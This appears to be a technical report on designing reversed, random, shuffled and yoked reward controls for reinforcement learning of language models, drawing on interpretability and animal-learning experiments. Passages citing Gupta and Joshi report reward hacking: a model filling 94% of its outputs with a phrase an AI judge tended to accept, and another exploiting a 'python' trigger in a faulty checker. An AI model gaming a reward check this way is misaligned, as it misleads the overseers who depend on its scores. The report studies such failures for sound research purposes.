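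Across four pairs of trained and untrained 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of it came from a change in answer format. Language models that read the responses independently put the share at 77%. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe, the share was only about 2%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The untrained model in that pair already boxed its answers when asked. Because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the scoring programs to tests their makers had not used them for, the 82% figure does not estimate how much published gains are inflated, but it does show how large the error can be. The same error can distort a comparison between arms. If one reward teaches the model to box its answers and another doesn't, a program that reads only boxed answers will give the two arms different scores even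 if they reason equally well. Every arm should therefore be scored with a program that reads answers in either form.

### Randomizing instead of removing

Researchers often disable part of a trained network by setting its values to zero, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that this can cause disruptions that would never occur in normal operation. It and *Causal Abstraction* describe alternatives, including replacing the values with their average or with the values the part took on another input. Using values from another input keeps them realistic and destroys only their connection to the current input, much as a random reward does. Three older experiments, on image classifiers, internal representations and prompts, used the same idea to overturn a popular interpretation.

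Saliency maps are images that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a classifier to its decision. Many look convincing because they highlight the object the classifier reports, such as a bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new classifier until it had memorized them, and compared its maps with the originals. A map that explains what the model learned should change in both tests. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed in both, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which has learned nothing, so a plausible map is not evidence that the method has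 explained the model.

For some methods, the result depended on the measure of similarity. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, and the maps still matched well if one ignored the sign of each pixel's contribution. With the signs included, the correlation dropped to about zero almost immediately. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) applied the test to images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided BackProp passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how one randomizes the weights. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore still pass on another. Researchers still use the check, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

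The second experiment tested probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. High accuracy alone doesn't show that the model represents the property, because the probe sees the right labels during its own training and may have learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang devised a control with random labels, which a probe should be able to predict only through its own capacity to learn. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. Simple linear probes were more selective than larger ones that tagged parts of speech about equally well.

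*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned an assumption behind this control, too. It gave every distinct word a random part of speech and found that its own probe reached 74.5% accuracy on this task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The measure assumes that the activations contain nothing useful for the random task. Random labels do remove the connection to grammar, but activations that identify the word will still help a probe learn any fixed list of word labels.

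More recent controls break a specified connection. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave every state at a given position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed the second control, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still teaches control tasks as a basic method. *Probe with Participation Trophies* proposes random-reward training itself as a probe, because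 random rewards cannot teach the model the answers.

The third experiment randomized the answers in a prompt's solved examples, which often help a language model do better at a task. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the correct answers with random ones from the same set of options, and accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped more by showing the possible answers, the kind of input to expect and the overall format than by matching each input to its correct answer. Even random English words as answers worked significantly better than no answers when the model had no access to the options. Leaving out the examples altogether would have removed all of this at once, and the drop in accuracy would have looked like evidence that the correct answers mattered.

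Examples with random answers can't show whether a model ignores the pairing of inputs and answers or notices it but relies on what it already knows. Systematically wrong answers would be a stronger test, since a model that follows the examples should do worse than chance.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* replaced math problems with strings of random tokens and trained a model on them with random rewards, so neither the questions nor the rewards could teach it any mathematics. The model initially solved 20.5% of real test problems. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. Without it, accuracy never rose above 23%, so the large gains depended on that instruction.

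## Building reversed and random rewards, and checking that they took effect

Researchers can build a reversed or random arm in several ways. Two rules that look equivalent can train a model differently, and some reversals change nothing.

### Ways to reverse a reward

The simplest way to reverse a component added to other rewards is to change the sign of its weight, so that *r*₀ + *w*·*c* becomes *r*₀ − *w*·*c*. When the whole reward is 1 or 0, researchers usually replace *r* with 1 − *r*. If only the first of four answers is correct, the rewards change from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1, 1). Under GRPO, the correct answer's advantage goes from +1.73 to −1.73, and each wrong answer's goes from −0.58 to +0.58. The advantages change sign in any group, because the constant 1 cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

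However, the share of answers that earn the reward rises from 25% to 75%. This doesn't affect GRPO, but it may affect other algorithms. For example, the method in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) compares each outcome with a historical baseline instead of with other answers to the same prompt, so the baseline has to be reversed along with the reward. If a reversed run started with the original reward's baseline of 0.25, wrong answers would score +0.75 and correct ones only −0.25, and the run would at first reinforce errors much more than it discouraged correct answers.

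Even under GRPO, the original and reversed arms are mirror images only at the start. At 25% accuracy, about 32% of groups of four are all correct or all wrong and produce no update. That share falls to 12.5% if accuracy in the original arm rises to 50%, and rises to 66% if accuracy in the reversed arm falls to 10%. The reversed arm therefore learns from fewer groups as its accuracy falls, while the original arm at first learns from more as its accuracy rises.

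Changing the sign needs more care when one reward component depends on another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes giving an easy reward only to answers that also meet a harder goal, so that the model can't concentrate on the easy one. For example, a brevity bonus might go only to correct answers, with correctness and brevity each worth 1. The total rewards for correct short, correct long, wrong short and wrong long answers are then (2, 1, 0, 0). Changing the bonus's sign gives (0, 1, 0, 0), so a correct short answer earns the same as a wrong one. If accuracy fell in an arm trained this way, the weaker reward for correctness could be the cause. Moving the bonus to correct long answers instead gives (1, 2, 0, 0), which reverses the preference for brevity but still rewards both correct answers more than the wrong ones.

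Another kind of reversal rewards one specific wrong answer. Wu and colleagues compared 1 − *r*, which rewards every wrong answer, with a reward for matching the model's own most common wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model writes 12, 15, 15 and 9. The 9 gets an advantage of +0.58 under 1 − *r*, but −1 when only 15 is rewarded. A model can also earn 1 − *r* by writing nonsense, whereas to match a specific wrong answer it must still give a definite answer and perhaps do most of the same reasoning. On newly generated arithmetic problems, 1 − *r* quickly ruined a Qwen model's performance, while rewarding the common wrong answer left it near its starting level or produced small, unstable gains.

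A wrong key is a weak reversal if the reward gives partial credit. For their arithmetic problems, Wu and colleagues designed a score that takes off up to half a point for absolute error and up to half for relative error. With such a score and a wrong key of 8,600, the correct answer 8,586 would still earn about 0.5, because its relative error is tiny. (Some supposedly wrong keys also turn out to be right.)

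When a language model grades answers against a written rubric, researchers can reverse the reward by subtracting the model's score from the maximum or by rewriting the rubric to ask for the opposite. The two methods can give different rewards because the judge makes errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If a quarter of the answers are correct, this judge accepts 46% of them. Subtracting its verdicts from 1 rewards the other 54%. Rewriting the rubric to ask for wrong answers rewards 71%, if the judge makes errors at the same rates.

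The choice between subtracting the score and rewriting the rubric matters most if the judge has a weakness the model can exploit. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. Subtracting the score would penalize this phrase, so the habit would look like an effect of the incentive's direction. Under a rewritten rubric, the judge would probably still accept the phrase, and the habit would appear in both arms. Subtraction is therefore the right reversal for a claim about the whole score, and rewriting is better for a claim about the rubric's criteria. Rewriting also requires deciding what counts as the opposite, since the opposite of "cites accurate sources" could be citing false sources or citing none.

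### Reversals that do nothing

In a group where the two correct answers are also the two short ones, *r*₀ = (1, 1, 0, 0) and *c* = (1, 1, 0, 0). With *w* = 0.5, the original total is (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0) and the reversed total is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). GRPO turns both into advantages of (1, 1, −1, −1), so reversing the bonus does not change the update.

The reversed bonus narrows the gap between the two pairs of answers without changing their order, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the gap to its former size. With *w* = 1 the reversed totals would all be zero, and only a weight above 1 would reverse the advantages in this group. Liu and colleagues give a simpler example with two answers per prompt, in which totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce the same pair of advantages.

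Changing the algorithm helps only partly. Without the division, the advantages in the example would be ±0.75 in the original arm and ±0.25 in the reversed arm, so the reversed bonus would weaken the push toward short answers but not reverse it. Liu and colleagues propose normalizing each component separately before adding them. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that this preserves differences between components that GRPO discards. In the example, it gives ±1.5 and ±0.5 before a final rescaling across the batch, so short answers still have the higher advantage in both arms.

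When every answer in a group has the same *r*₀, for example because all four are wrong, reversing the component changes the sign of every advantage, even at a weight of 0.01. With a small weight, the reversal may therefore take effect only on problems that the model always or never solves. On the rest, the reversed arm may be almost identical to the original.

Researchers can detect this before training by computing the advantages for a batch of saved answers under both rewards and counting how many change sign. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports a similar count for a length adjustment applied to a quality score. The adjustment changed the sign of 11.73% of advantages when the quality scores were fine-grained, but only 0.30% when the same scores were converted to pass or fail. A pass-or-fail score leaves a wide gap between good and bad answers, and length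 seldom closes it. A length component added to a correctness reward may therefore need a large weight before reversing it has much effect.

### Rewards whose reversal leaves the best policy unchanged

A reversed reward can also change the updates without changing which behavior is best. Designers often add small rewards for progress toward a distant goal, which is called *shaping*. Done carelessly, this can distract the learner. An agent that earns a point for every step toward the goal, with no penalty for stepping back, can do better by walking back and forth than by arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a *potential*, to every state *s*, and a move from *s* to *s*′ earns

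$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount applied to future rewards. Any policy that is best with these extra rewards is also best without them.

For example, suppose γ is 1 and the potential is 0 at the start, 1 halfway, 3 next to the goal and 0 once the episode ends. The moves earn +1, +2 and −3, which add up to zero. Any detour also adds up to zero, because stepping back loses what stepping forward earned. Reversing the reward gives −1, −2 and +3, which is shaping with the potential −Φ. The original, removed and reversed arms therefore all have the same best policy, so comparing them can reveal only an effect on learning.

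That effect can still be large. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the future reward for each action in each state. He proved that, given the same experience, an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(*s*). Reversing the shaping is therefore equivalent to lowering the initial estimates by Φ(*s*). Wiewiora notes that an agent whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal, whereas high estimates can make the time polynomial in deterministic environments. With a fixed amount of training, an agent with reversed shaping might never reach the goal, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the reversed reward had made avoiding the goal worthwhile.

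Under GRPO with one total reward per answer, this kind of shaping may have no effect. All answers in a group start from the same prompt, so if the potential is zero at the end of every answer and γ is 1, each answer's shaping rewards add up to the same constant, −Φ(prompt). *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO measures each answer against the group mean, so this constant cancels.

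Rewards for progress do not cancel in this way if the final potential differs between answers. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions by searching for evidence in several steps. One of their rewards equals the increase, at each step, in the share of the required evidence found. These increases add up to the share found by the end. The total is therefore higher when the model finds all the evidence than when it finds none, and reversing this reward would penalize finding evidence.

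### Three kinds of random reward

If a reward is independent of the answer, every answer in a group has the same expected reward, so the average update is zero, at least before clipping. Each individual update still moves the model, because some answers receive higher rewards by chance. A random arm should preserve as much as possible of the original reward's pattern, including how often answers differ in reward and by how much, and randomization methods vary in how well they do this.

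The most common method is to decide each answer's reward by a separate coin toss. This removes any link to behavior, but it also spreads the rewards differently across prompts. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 5% correct. In groups of four, only about 26% of groups contain both correct and wrong answers and produce an update. With a coin weighted to the overall success rate of 47.5%, 87% of groups would produce one, so the random arm would get more than three times as many updates as the original. The problem is realistic, since in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* 430 of 902 groups (47.7%) had no variation in reward. With a fair coin and groups of eight, fewer than 1% of groups would have no variation.

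Shuffling solves this by randomly redistributing the rewards that the answers to a prompt earned among those same answers. A group with rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0) still has one reward of 1, so the sizes of the advantages don't change. The correct answer keeps its reward one time in four, so its advantage averages ¼ × 1.73 − ¾ × 0.58, or zero. Shuffling doesn't change a group whose answers all earned the same reward.

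Huang and colleagues used this control for individual search steps. In one version of their training, they credited each search according to the evidence it found, which raised the average answer score to 54.34, from 51.25 when only the final answer was rewarded. For the control, they shuffled the nonzero credits among attempts at the same question and the same search step. The benefit depended on keeping each credit with the search that had earned it.

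Shuffling also has limits. If the algorithm doesn't subtract the group mean, a weak link between behavior and reward remains. In a group of four, a correct answer adds 1 to the total reward, which raises its own reward by a quarter on average. Shuffling only one reward component also removes its correlation with the others. If short answers are usually correct, the original brevity bonus also reinforces correctness, but the shuffled bonus doesn't.

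A fixed random rule is a different kind of treatment because the same answer always earns the same reward. Suppose a program converts each final answer into an arbitrary number and gives a reward whenever that number is even. The rule has nothing to do with correctness, but a model that encounters the problem repeatedly can learn which answers are rewarded. Models can readily learn arbitrary rules. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

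A fixed random rule can help test whether any learnable reward would produce the behavior, but it isn't a random arm by this report's definition. It can also arise by accident, for example if the program seeds its coin toss with the text of the answer. The mistake usually shows up in the training log. With a fair coin, the average reward should stay near 50% throughout training, so a steady rise means the model has found something to learn.

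### A scale from accurate to reversed

Many rewards are neither accurate nor fully random. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) places binary rewards on a single scale using Youden's index, *J*, a measure used to evaluate diagnostic tests. *J* is the share of correct answers that earn the reward (the true-positive rate) minus the share of wrong answers that earn it (the false-positive rate).

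| Reward | Correct answers that earn it | Wrong answers that earn it | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| The model judge described above | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Accurate, with 30% of verdicts flipped | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Fair coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The model judge, subtracted from 1 | 16.2% | 66.4% | −0.50 |
| 1 − *r* | 0% | 100% | −1 |

In Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong answers by

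$$\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a quarter of the answers are correct, an accurate reward has a σ of 0.433 and a gap of 2.31, which matches the earlier example (1.73 + 0.58). The model judge has a gap of about 1.01. Reversing either reward changes the sign of its gap but not its size. The analysis predicts that accuracy rises when *J* is positive, drifts when it is zero and falls when it is negative. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the verdicts. Accuracy on new problems improved above zero and got worse below it.

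*J* predicts the direction of learning better than its outcome. According to the theory, a positive *J* below 1 only slows learning down, and the model eventually reaches the same accuracy. Some results in Gupta and Joshi's survey fit this prediction and others contradict it. One Qwen model reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions (*J* = 0.2), compared with 75.85% without flips. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped. In Rad and colleagues' own experiment, the final score was 20.8 without errors. At a *J* of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones.

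The theory assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, which isn't true of a checker with a "python" loophole. If the model rarely writes the trigger at first, *J* starts close to 1 and doesn't predict the collapse. The basic version of the theory also leaves out clipping, so it can't be used to determine what random rewards do in practice.

*J* is still a good check on how an arm was built. Researchers can run each arm's reward program on a few hundred answers whose correctness they know and see whether *J* is positive, near zero or negative, as intended. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, a fair-coin reward will give a *J* between about −0.14 and 0.14 in 95% of samples. The check needs repeating during training because *J* can change as the model's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but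 only 17% from stronger ones, which would lower *J* by about 0.5 if the checker still accepted correct answers at the same rate.

### Checking meaning, delivery and sign

Even if a reward program is correct, its output may not reach the model as intended. A *manipulation check* measures whether the altered reward was as intended and whether it affected the updates. Much of *LocusRL* by Luan and colleagues is about such checks, including whether a reward means what researchers think it does, whether it reaches the updates, and whether it enters the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) as described. They found problems with all three in their Connect Four experiments.

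Luan and colleagues gave some of their players extra rewards for individual moves, which a language model had scored in advance. They compared all 9,954 stored scores with the rules of the game and found that 79.8% had the right sign. Of 3,444 avoidable tactical errors, 556 had positive scores. Reversing the rewards would have penalized those 556 errors, so the reversed arm would have received some correct feedback. The rule they first used to judge the scores was also faulty, because it classed moves as necessary defenses even when the opponent could win on the next turn whatever the player did.

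Another weakness was that the program looked up each move in the stored list and gave no extra reward if the move was missing. In the first batch of runs, it found only 34% of the moves made by a small neural network and 43% of those made by a Qwen model, so reversing the scores would not have changed the reward for most moves.

Under GRPO, a reward has no effect if every answer in the group earns the same amount. When *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* applied GRPO to household tasks in ALFWorld, 43% of the logged updates for a 4-billion-parameter model and 49% for an 8-billion-parameter one had zero gradient. It is therefore worth logging, for every arm, how often the total reward varies within a group, how often the component being tested does, and how large the resulting advantages are.

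The most serious problem was the sign of the training weights. Luan and colleagues' Qwen players learned from the recorded moves of a simple teacher program. According to the original description, a good result made the teacher's moves more likely and a bad result made them less likely. But in one batch with an advantage of about −1.70, the logged weight was +0.25, and in another with an advantage of about +0.30, it was +1.25. All 1,400 logged weights in one set of runs were between 0.25 and 1.25. The players imitated the teacher after losses as well as wins, only less strongly. If the weights stayed positive, a reversed reward could have changed how strongly the players imitated particular moves, but it could not have taught them to avoid any.

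A small test can catch such errors before a full run. Researchers can take one answer that the reward is supposed to favor, perform a single update, and check whether the answer becomes more likely, or less likely in the reversed arm.

The best-known reversed reward in language-model training was an accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes training a model to continue texts in ways that people rated highly. The objective was *r* − β·KL, where *r* is a reward based on human ratings and β·KL is a weighted penalty for drifting away from ordinary language. When the team reorganized its code, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, because reversing the whole objective gives −*r* + β·KL, which also rewards drift. But the same bug also reversed the penalty's sign, and training still kept the model close to natural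 language, as if the objective had been −*r* − β·KL.

The resulting text was fluent, but raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop the process, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt an assembly line. An automatic stop when a manipulation check fails would serve the same purpose. The accident also shows that the outcome of a deliberate reversal depends heavily on which terms change sign. The reversed arm should leave the KL penalty unchanged, or it will test two changes at once.

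### Influence without benefit in Connect Four

In a separate experiment, whose overall win rates appeared earlier, Luan and colleagues deliberately reversed a reward and thoroughly checked the reversal. They trained small neural networks to play Connect Four, with three seeds per arm and 20,000 games per seed. All three arms rewarded the final result. In two of them, a rule-based program also scored each move, giving 1.0 for an immediate win, 0.8 for creating two threats at once, 0.6 for creating one threat, 0.3 for a necessary block, and negative scores for missed wins and blocks. One arm used these scores unchanged, and the other reversed their signs. For each seed, the three arms started from identical networks, and the two scoring programs gave exactly opposite scores for the same moves.

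Each trained player then played 60 games:

| Seed | Final reward only | With move scores | With reversed move scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 wins | 30 wins | 1 win |
| 2 | 27 wins | 27 wins | 1 win |
| 3 | 38 wins | 27 wins | 3 wins |
| Win rate | 57.2% | 46.7% | 2.8% |

The gap between the two scored arms is large for every seed, which shows that the move scores influenced learning, but not that they helped. Players trained with the original scores won no more games than players trained without scores, and for two of the three seeds they won fewer. The reversed arm shows only that rewarding bad moves is harmful, which doesn't imply that rewarding supposedly good moves helps.

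Luan and colleagues don't establish why the original scores failed to help. One possible reason is that the program added the move scores to the final reward at full weight. Creating two threats earned 1.2 points even if the opponent blocked both and went on to win, so the players may have learned partly to earn move scores rather than to win. The scoring program also used the old, faulty rule for defensive moves.

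The 54-point drop of the players with reversed scores below those without move scores may be partly due to the number of scores they received, and not only to the direction of those scores. Although the two scoring programs were exact opposites, the players with reversed scores received about 301,000 nonzero move scores during training, over all three seeds, and those with the original scores received about 122,000. The likely cause is that the reversed scores penalized immediate wins and rewarded missing them, which made games longer. Games in the reversed arm had about 11 recorded decisions each during training, compared with about 7 in the other two arms.

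## Same rewards, no link to behavior: yoked controls

Like the two scored arms in the Connect Four experiment, a random arm and the original can start with the same amount of reward and then diverge. Suppose all the problems are equally hard and accuracy in the original arm rises from 25% to 95%. The share of groups of four that produce an update then falls from 68% to 19%. In a random arm that rewards each answer with 25% probability, the share stays at 68%. Shuffling the rewards within each of the random arm's groups doesn't prevent this, because a model that isn't improving keeps producing the same mixture of right and wrong answers. If the random arm drifts further than the original, the extra updates may be the reason.

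A yoked arm avoids this, because each run receives its partner's rewards at the same points in training.

### Dogs with and without control

The best-known yoked experiment is Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*. They gave 64 electric shocks to each of 16 dogs held in a harness. Eight of the dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The other eight were yoked, and their panels did nothing. A third group of eight dogs received no shocks. A day later, every dog had ten trials in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The yoked dogs failed to escape on an average of 7.25 trials, compared with 2.63 for the dogs that had been able to end the shocks and 2.25 for the unshocked dogs. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed on at least nine trials.

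Both shocked groups had received about the same shocks, so the shocks alone could not explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks, an explanation that became known as *learned helplessness*.

Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, define control by comparing the probability of an outcome when the animal makes a response with its probability when the animal doesn't. If food arrives 50% of the time after a lever press and 20% of the time without one, the animal has some control over it. The animal has no control if the two probabilities are equal for every response. When the reward is for correct answers, the difference between these probabilities is the *J* of the previous section. Among answers to the same prompt, *J* should be zero for a yoked reward.

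In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) describe the evidence, mostly from rats, in *From helplessness to controllability*. Prolonged shock activates serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which makes the animal passive whether or not it has learned anything about control. An animal that can end the shock learns that it has control, and its prefrontal cortex then suppresses the response. Blocking the brainstem cells prevented the passivity, and activating them with drugs produced it without any shock.

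Comparing the three groups of dogs could not have distinguished between these accounts. Suppose shock adds five failures in ten trials and control takes five away. The dogs with control will then do as well as unshocked dogs, just as they would if controllable shock had no effect. Similarly, if a behavior is equally common in the original arm and the untrained model, the incentive may still have had an effect that canceled out an effect of updating in general. Comparing the original arm with the yoked arm would reveal the incentive's effect.

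### Rescorla's "truly random" control

A similar problem arose in Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a tone predicts an event such as a shock. To demonstrate this learning, experimenters often used a comparison group that received tones and shocks but never a shock soon after a tone. Rescorla (1967), in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, objected that the tone is still informative for this group because it predicts a period without shock.

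His evidence came from dogs that had learned to respond regularly to avoid shocks. In one group, a tone that had never come shortly before a shock made the dogs respond less often, apparently because it reduced their fear. In another group, a tone that the dogs had heard without any shocks had little effect. The first group had therefore learned something about the tone that could distort a comparison. A reversed arm also teaches something, so it isn't a neutral baseline either.

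Rescorla proposed a "truly random" control, in which tones and shocks occur independently and sometimes coincide by chance. An experiment with dogs tested whether these coincidences could themselves condition the animal. Some dogs received tones and shocks at random times. Others had the same program but received only the shocks that fell within 30 seconds after a tone began. This second group had at least as many pairings of tone and shock as a truly random group would. The tone clearly frightened these dogs but had little effect on the random group. *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS* reports later experiments in which Rescorla found no conditioning when a shock was equally likely with and without the tone.

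Animals in a truly random group may still change a great deal. Rescorla did not regard this as a failure of the control, because the effect of the contingency is any further change in the experimental group. He also noticed that scattering shocks at random alters the intervals between them, so the groups differ in a second way. Yoking, which he mentions as the counterpart for learning from rewards, avoids this by giving both groups the same timing.

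### Why different individuals bias the comparison

In 1964, the psychologist Russell Church pointed out a flaw in yoked experiments. As Schulz explains it, each shock ends when the animal with control acts, so the shocks suit that animal better than its partner.

For example, suppose half the animals are sensitive, so they end a shock after 2 seconds and are harmed by any shock longer than 5 seconds. The other half are hardy, so they end a shock after 10 seconds and can tolerate 15. No animal with control is harmed, because each ends the shock before reaching its limit. But if partners are matched at random, a quarter of the pairs will have a hardy animal with control and a sensitive yoked one, which is harmed by the 10-second shocks. The yoked group therefore does worse even if control has no effect on learning. Adding pairs won't help, because 25% of the yoked animals will be harmed however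 many pairs there are.

Maier and Seligman replied that the objection doesn't apply to helplessness experiments, because the yoked group is the experimental group and the others are the controls. This is unconvincing, because relabeling the groups would not change the result in the example. The dog experiment may have made the problem worse, because each yoked dog received shocks of the average duration for the group that had control over them. In the example, that average is 6 seconds, which would harm every sensitive yoked animal, or half the group. This doesn't show that the bias was large in the actual experiment, where the difference between the groups was very large.

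One remedy is to use each animal as its own partner. *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning* describes mice that received a shock after every eighth press of one lever. The experimenters recorded the times of the shocks, then gave the same mouse access to a second lever and replayed the shocks on that schedule, regardless of what the mouse did.

Copies of a model are a better remedy because they start out identical, which removes the bias from initial differences. In the example, both would be sensitive or both hardy, and neither would come to harm. The copies diverge once they sample different answers, but Schulz argues that these random differences don't systematically favor either copy. A weaker form of the bias could perhaps return during training, because the rewards still depend on how one copy has developed. Schulz ruled this out in his second experiment by deciding all the answers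 and rewards before training.

### Yoked copies of a language model

Schulz measured how quickly a model learned a new task after earlier training with or without control over its rewards. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a text game in which it chose A or B twice. He first taught it to answer B and then A (BA). Pairs of copies then trained for 64 updates of eight games each. The *contingent* copy received a reward 90% of the time after BA and 10% of the time after any other answer. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both also received a penalty of 0.2 whenever they began with B, which represented the effort of pressing the panel.

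Across eight pairs, the contingent copies answered BA in 4,039 of 4,096 games and the yoked copies in 634. The yoked copies gave AA, the lower-cost answer, in 2,369 games. Their rewards didn't depend on their answers, but the cost did, so they learned to avoid it. The arm was therefore not fully yoked, and the decline of BA doesn't show what would have happened without any contingency.

Each copy then kept only its weights and learned a new version of the game with different answer tokens. Schulz measured each copy's *gain*, its average improvement over its starting score during 32 updates. The score was the expected reward minus the expected cost, with one point equal to 0.01. The contingent copies gained 4.02 points more than their twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16). The difference was positive in all eight pairs, with *p* = 0.0078 in an exact sign-flip test.

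Schulz tested each of the new game's four possible target answers separately. The advantage was largest for the equivalent of BA, at 5.39 points, and practice alone could explain that. But the contingent copies also learned faster when the target was the same answer twice, which they had not been rewarded for. They started 2.36 and 0.88 points behind their twins in the probability of giving these two answers, but were 9.66 and 12.21 points ahead after four updates. By 16 updates both kinds of copy were close to the maximum, so control affected how fast they learned but not their final performance.

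The result held for eight more starting models, with an average difference of 3.02 points, and for four versions of the larger Qwen3-1.7B, with a difference of 3.90. For the reversed target, AB, the difference on those eight models was only 0.61 points, with an interval that included zero. All the copies had kept practicing AB in a separate rehearsal game, so they had less left to learn.

### Benefit, harm and practice

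The difference between twins was mostly a benefit of having control over rewards. Compared with the reference copies, which did the rehearsal but received no rewards, the contingent copies gained 3.81 points more and the yoked copies gained 0.56 points more (interval −0.22 to 1.50). The yoked copies may also have gained from learning to avoid the cost, which could have masked some harm from the uninformative rewards.

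Schulz considers it an open question whether animals show such a gain over untreated ones, since the dogs with control did no better than unshocked dogs. *Metaplasticity and behavior*, a review of learning in the spinal cord, describes rats that learned faster than unshocked rats after controlling a shock to the leg, while their yoked partners failed to learn. The researchers had adjusted the shocks so that all the rats responded equally strongly at the start. But the rats with control had already practiced with this kind of shock, so their gain may not mean that control speeds up learning in general.

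Practice could also explain much of the contingent copies' advantage. They had answered BA in almost every game, while their twins mostly had not. Schulz therefore trained more copies to imitate the contingent copies' answers in the same order, without rewards for individual games. These copies gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the contingent copies. Imitation is a different training method, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that a model can get most of the benefit without any rewards.

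In an ordinary training run, a yoked arm would be hard to interpret because the two models soon write different answers and learn from different text, even though their rewards are equal. Suppose accuracy training also makes a model more polite, but the yoked model doesn't change. The reward may have favored polite answers directly, or the model may have become more polite because it wrote more careful solutions. Both effects depend on the link between reward and behavior, so the yoked arm can't separate them. That requires another control in which the answers are also the same.

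### Fixing the answers as well as the rewards

In his second experiment, Schulz wrote all the answers in advance. Both copies in a pair trained on the same answers in the same order, with two BA answers and two rewards in every batch of eight. The contingent copy always received its rewards for the BA answers, while the other copy received them for two answers chosen at random. This time, no answer carried a penalty.

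The update used each reward minus the average of the other seven, so a rewarded answer counted as 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86, and an unrewarded one as 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. For the contingent copy, BA always counted as +0.86. For the other copy, it counted as +0.86 a quarter of the time and −0.29 the rest of the time, which averages to zero.

Both copies then learned a new task that had a different prompt and required three answers in a row, each with three options. Schulz used supervised training for this, so neither copy needed rewards. Over the first eight updates, the contingent copies gained 8.67 points more than the others in the probability of a fully correct response (95% interval 7.71 to 9.45), and the difference was positive in all 16 pairs. The measure and the task differed from those in the first experiment, so this doesn't mean that fixing the answers doubled the effect.

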